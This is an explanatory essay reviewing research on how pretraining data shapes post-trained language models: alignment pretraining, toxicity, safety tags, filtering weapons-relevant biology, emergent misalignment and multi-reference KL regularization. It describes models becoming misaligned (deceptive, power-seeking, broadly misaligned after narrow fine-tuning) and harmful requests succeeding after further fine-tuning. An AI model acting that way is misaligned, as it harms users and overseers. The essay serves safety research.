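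The prediction of a constant factor fails, however, because the factors run from 0.26 to 11. Some variation is expected, since these rates are averages over many questions and the base models saw differently worded prompts, but not this much. Post-training narrowed the range of rates across models from 1–74% to 9–43%. SFT would do this, because it moves every model toward the same examples. Post-training even made some of the best-behaved models worse. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because its safety examples mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, not deception or power-seeking.

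DPO probably changed less, because its β was 5. At that value, the optimum multiplies the odds of a response that raters prefer four times out of five by only 1.3. The experiment therefore mainly shows what survives SFT. It included no reinforcement learning, which most developers now use heavily.

There are other reasons for caution. The researchers generated about 2,800 synthetic documents based on each test scenario, and even the held-back questions share the same format and themes. Fictional stories about virtuous AI characters, which resembled the test less, worked much less well. The researchers did only one training run per mixture. OLMo-2 7B, an open model that other developers made without these documents, scored 7.7% on the same test with the same prompt, so a different training recipe can do equally well.

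Tice and colleagues describe the loss of ability as minimal. The average score on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the documents about well-behaved AI appeared throughout pretraining, and to 47% when they came late. The model that saw them throughout had larger drops on easy science questions, from 85% to 74%, and on everyday physical reasoning, from 66% to 55%. Each result comes from a single run, so some of this could be chance.

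### When bad examples make a better model

The strangest result comes from the model trained on text about misaligned AI throughout pretraining. As a base model it was slightly worse than the unfiltered one, but after post-training it was clearly better, at 21% against 34%, and 15% against 31% on the held-out questions. The same kind of text did lasting harm when it was introduced late. Those models ended at 42–43%, although they were trained on only about a tenth as many of the documents.

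Tice and colleagues tentatively suggest that post-training removes bad behavior more easily when the model has been exposed to it early in training. The idea comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), who studied toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The table compares no 4chan text with 10%. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and a higher prediction loss means the model is worse at predicting ordinary text.

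| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Steering here means shifting the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity. The toxic text made the untreated model more toxic, but DPO and steering then reduced its toxicity far more than they reduced the clean model's. DPO and weak steering added very little to the loss. Strong steering gave a loss of 3.23 instead of 2.88, which raises perplexity from about 18 to 25. Toxicity after DPO was higher with 20% 4chan text than with 10%, so adding more did not keep helping.

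Li and colleagues attribute this to how networks store concepts. A network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so concepts must share directions. If the model rarely sees toxic text, its direction for toxicity overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, and pushing against it disturbs them too. More toxic examples give toxicity a more separate direction. In a toy network, the overlap did shrink as the rare data became more common. The evidence from OLMo-1B is weaker, because simple classifiers reading the activations became only about one percentage point better at recognizing toxicity. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), an older study, is consistent with this explanation. It found that filtering toxic text out of pretraining makes a model less able to recognize toxicity as well as less likely to produce it.

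The formula for π* doesn't capture this effect because it has no term for how easily a network can change one behavior without changing others. A worse prior can therefore lead to a better model if it makes training more effective.

It is doubtful that this explains the result for misaligned AI. In the toxicity experiment, SFT left the two models almost equal. But SFT probably accounted for most of the change in *Alignment Pretraining*, where its safety examples were mostly about other risks. The puzzling model's misalignment also fell sharply before post-training, in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues have no explanation for that drop. Chance also remains a possible explanation until someone repeats the run.

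### Labeling bad text instead of removing it

If a model benefits from training on bad text, a developer can keep the text but mark it as bad. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tests several ways of doing this with models of 124 million parameters. One method weights each sentence x in the training loss by exp(R(x)/β), where R(x) is the sentence's score from an automatic judge. Ideally, this produces the distribution of the pretraining text multiplied by exp(R/β), which is the familiar reweighted target with internet text as the prior in place of a base model.

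A simpler method, conditional training, worked better overall. It puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence according to its score, so the model learns both kinds of text and how to tell them apart. Users then start their prompts with the "good" marker. This lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and kept performance on other tasks close to that of ordinary pretraining. Toxicity stayed much higher when the model had ordinary pretraining first and then conditional training on 1.6 billion tokens, about half the size of the pretraining set, than when it had conditional training from the start.

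*Safety Pretraining*, by Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), applies the idea to 1.7-billion-parameter models. They scored web text for safety and had a language model rewrite risky passages to explain the danger. They turned the worst passages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into moral lessons. They also scattered a warning tag through unsafe text, so that a search during generation could discard continuations likely to lead to the tag.

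All the models then received the same kind of instruction tuning, which included safety examples. Afterward they looked equally safe, with almost no harmful requests succeeding. The difference appeared only after further fine-tuning on harmless school mathematics.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeed after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
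| Safest text and rewritten risky text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags | 8.4% |

A test right after instruction tuning would have missed the base model's influence. This fits evidence that post-training often suppresses a behavior without removing it. When Maini and colleagues added the tags only during fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training.

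However, safety training normally teaches refusals, so part of the gain may come from moving a large amount of safety training to an earlier stage. Scores on standard benchmarks were about the same as with ordinary pretraining. It is less clear whether the models refuse too many harmless requests, because the paper's introduction reports a modest increase in such refusals and its results section finds none.

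Training on only the safest text made the model slightly less safe, whereas filtering out AI text in *Alignment Pretraining* reduced misalignment a little, so removing text doesn't have a consistent effect on behavior. The best time to start adding safety data also varies. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), starting 20% to 60% of the way through pretraining often gave the most robust models under ordinary sampling, but starting at the beginning was better for models that developers would later steer toward safe outputs.

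### Removing knowledge

The case for filtering is stronger when the aim is to keep a model from knowing something. A model can be rude or deceptive in many ways after reading almost any text, but it can't easily reconstruct specific technical facts it has never read. In the formula, the prior gives almost no probability to answers that need those facts.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their filter first looked for suspicious terms. The stricter version removed every document with at least two such terms, between 8% and 9% of the data. In the other version, for the last stage of pretraining, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

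O'Brien and colleagues then pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters and tested them on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. When the models could not see the answer choices side by side, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. These models remained resistant through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as the post-training safeguards in the comparison withstood. Filtering caused no observed loss in unrelated abilities.

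The filtered models differed most clearly from post-trained ones when further training wasn't meant to recover the harmful knowledge. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of a harmful topic, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the topic.

The models' lack of knowledge did not stop them from answering when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, because they could still read and use it. Circuit breaking did prevent this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood further training and such a passage together. The models also had no instruction tuning, so the experiment shows that the knowledge stays missing after hostile fine-tuning, but not how a finished assistant would behave.

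### Predicting the result from the base model

If the base model shapes the outcome so strongly, we might be able to predict what fine-tuning will do. One case that is hard to predict is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as risky financial advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions.

A better prior did not reliably prevent misalignment after later fine-tuning. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. Pretraining can still affect how far misalignment spreads. In an artificial setting, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of misaligned examples in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%. Across that range, misalignment in other domains after narrow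 fine-tuning rose from about 7% to 15% on the hardest task but stayed between 15% and 18% on the easiest.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied which questions a model would answer badly. They fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on various narrow datasets, then had other language models score the answers to hundreds of questions for harmlessness. The pretrained model's score on a question had an average correlation of about 0.3 with the score after fine-tuning, which accounts for only about 9% of the variation between questions.

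The models' internal activations were more informative. Before the narrow fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues recorded the activations for each question after the model had read it but before it answered. A simple statistical model based on these activations explained 20–50% of the variation in later scores.

This is only a limited forecast, because the statistical model had to learn from scores obtained after fine-tuning. A developer would have to fine-tune the model and test it on some questions before the method could predict its scores on others. The method does not predict whether one base model will turn out safer than another. Activations from the instruction-tuned model also worked as well as those from the pretrained one, and some questions may draw harmful answers from any model. The results therefore do not isolate what comes from pretraining.

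### Combining several reference models

Pretraining a new model is expensive, but a developer can also change the prior by using several existing models at once. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives what happens. Give each reference model πᵢ a weight αᵢ, with the weights adding up to one, and replace the usual penalty with β·Σ αᵢ·KL(π‖πᵢ). Each divergence contains the same log π, so the sum only replaces log π0 with a weighted average of the models' log-probabilities. The optimum is

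π*(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^α₁ · π₂(y|x)^α₂ · … · exp( r(x,y)/β ).

The new prior is a weighted geometric mean, so if any model gives a response zero probability, the combination does too. With the reversed penalty, KL(πᵢ‖π), the prior is the ordinary weighted average, which gives nonzero probability to every response that at least one model can give.

Suppose two models with equal weights answer the headache question, and one of them is dangerously fond of the overdose.

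| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Geometric mean | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller | 89% | 50% | 90.4% | 69.5% |
| Rest in a dark room | 1% | 50% | 9.6% | 25.5% |
| Overdose | 10% | 0.0001% | 0.04% | 5.0% |

The overdose is more than a hundred times rarer under the geometric mean than under the average, because a very low probability from either model pulls the geometric mean down sharply. For the same reason, a good answer that only one model often gives also becomes rarer. The cautious base model that Cohen and colleagues proposed goes further, since it would use the lower of the two probabilities for each answer.

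Combining models in this way cancels biases only where the models disagree. Under the geometric mean, the log-odds between two answers are the weighted average of the models' log-odds. If one of two equally weighted models prefers "freedom" to "love" by 3 to 1 and the other prefers "love" by 3 to 1, the combined prior is even. But a 3 to 1 preference that both models share stays at 3 to 1, and models pretrained on much the same web pages probably share many biases. The paper proves its results but does not test them on language models.
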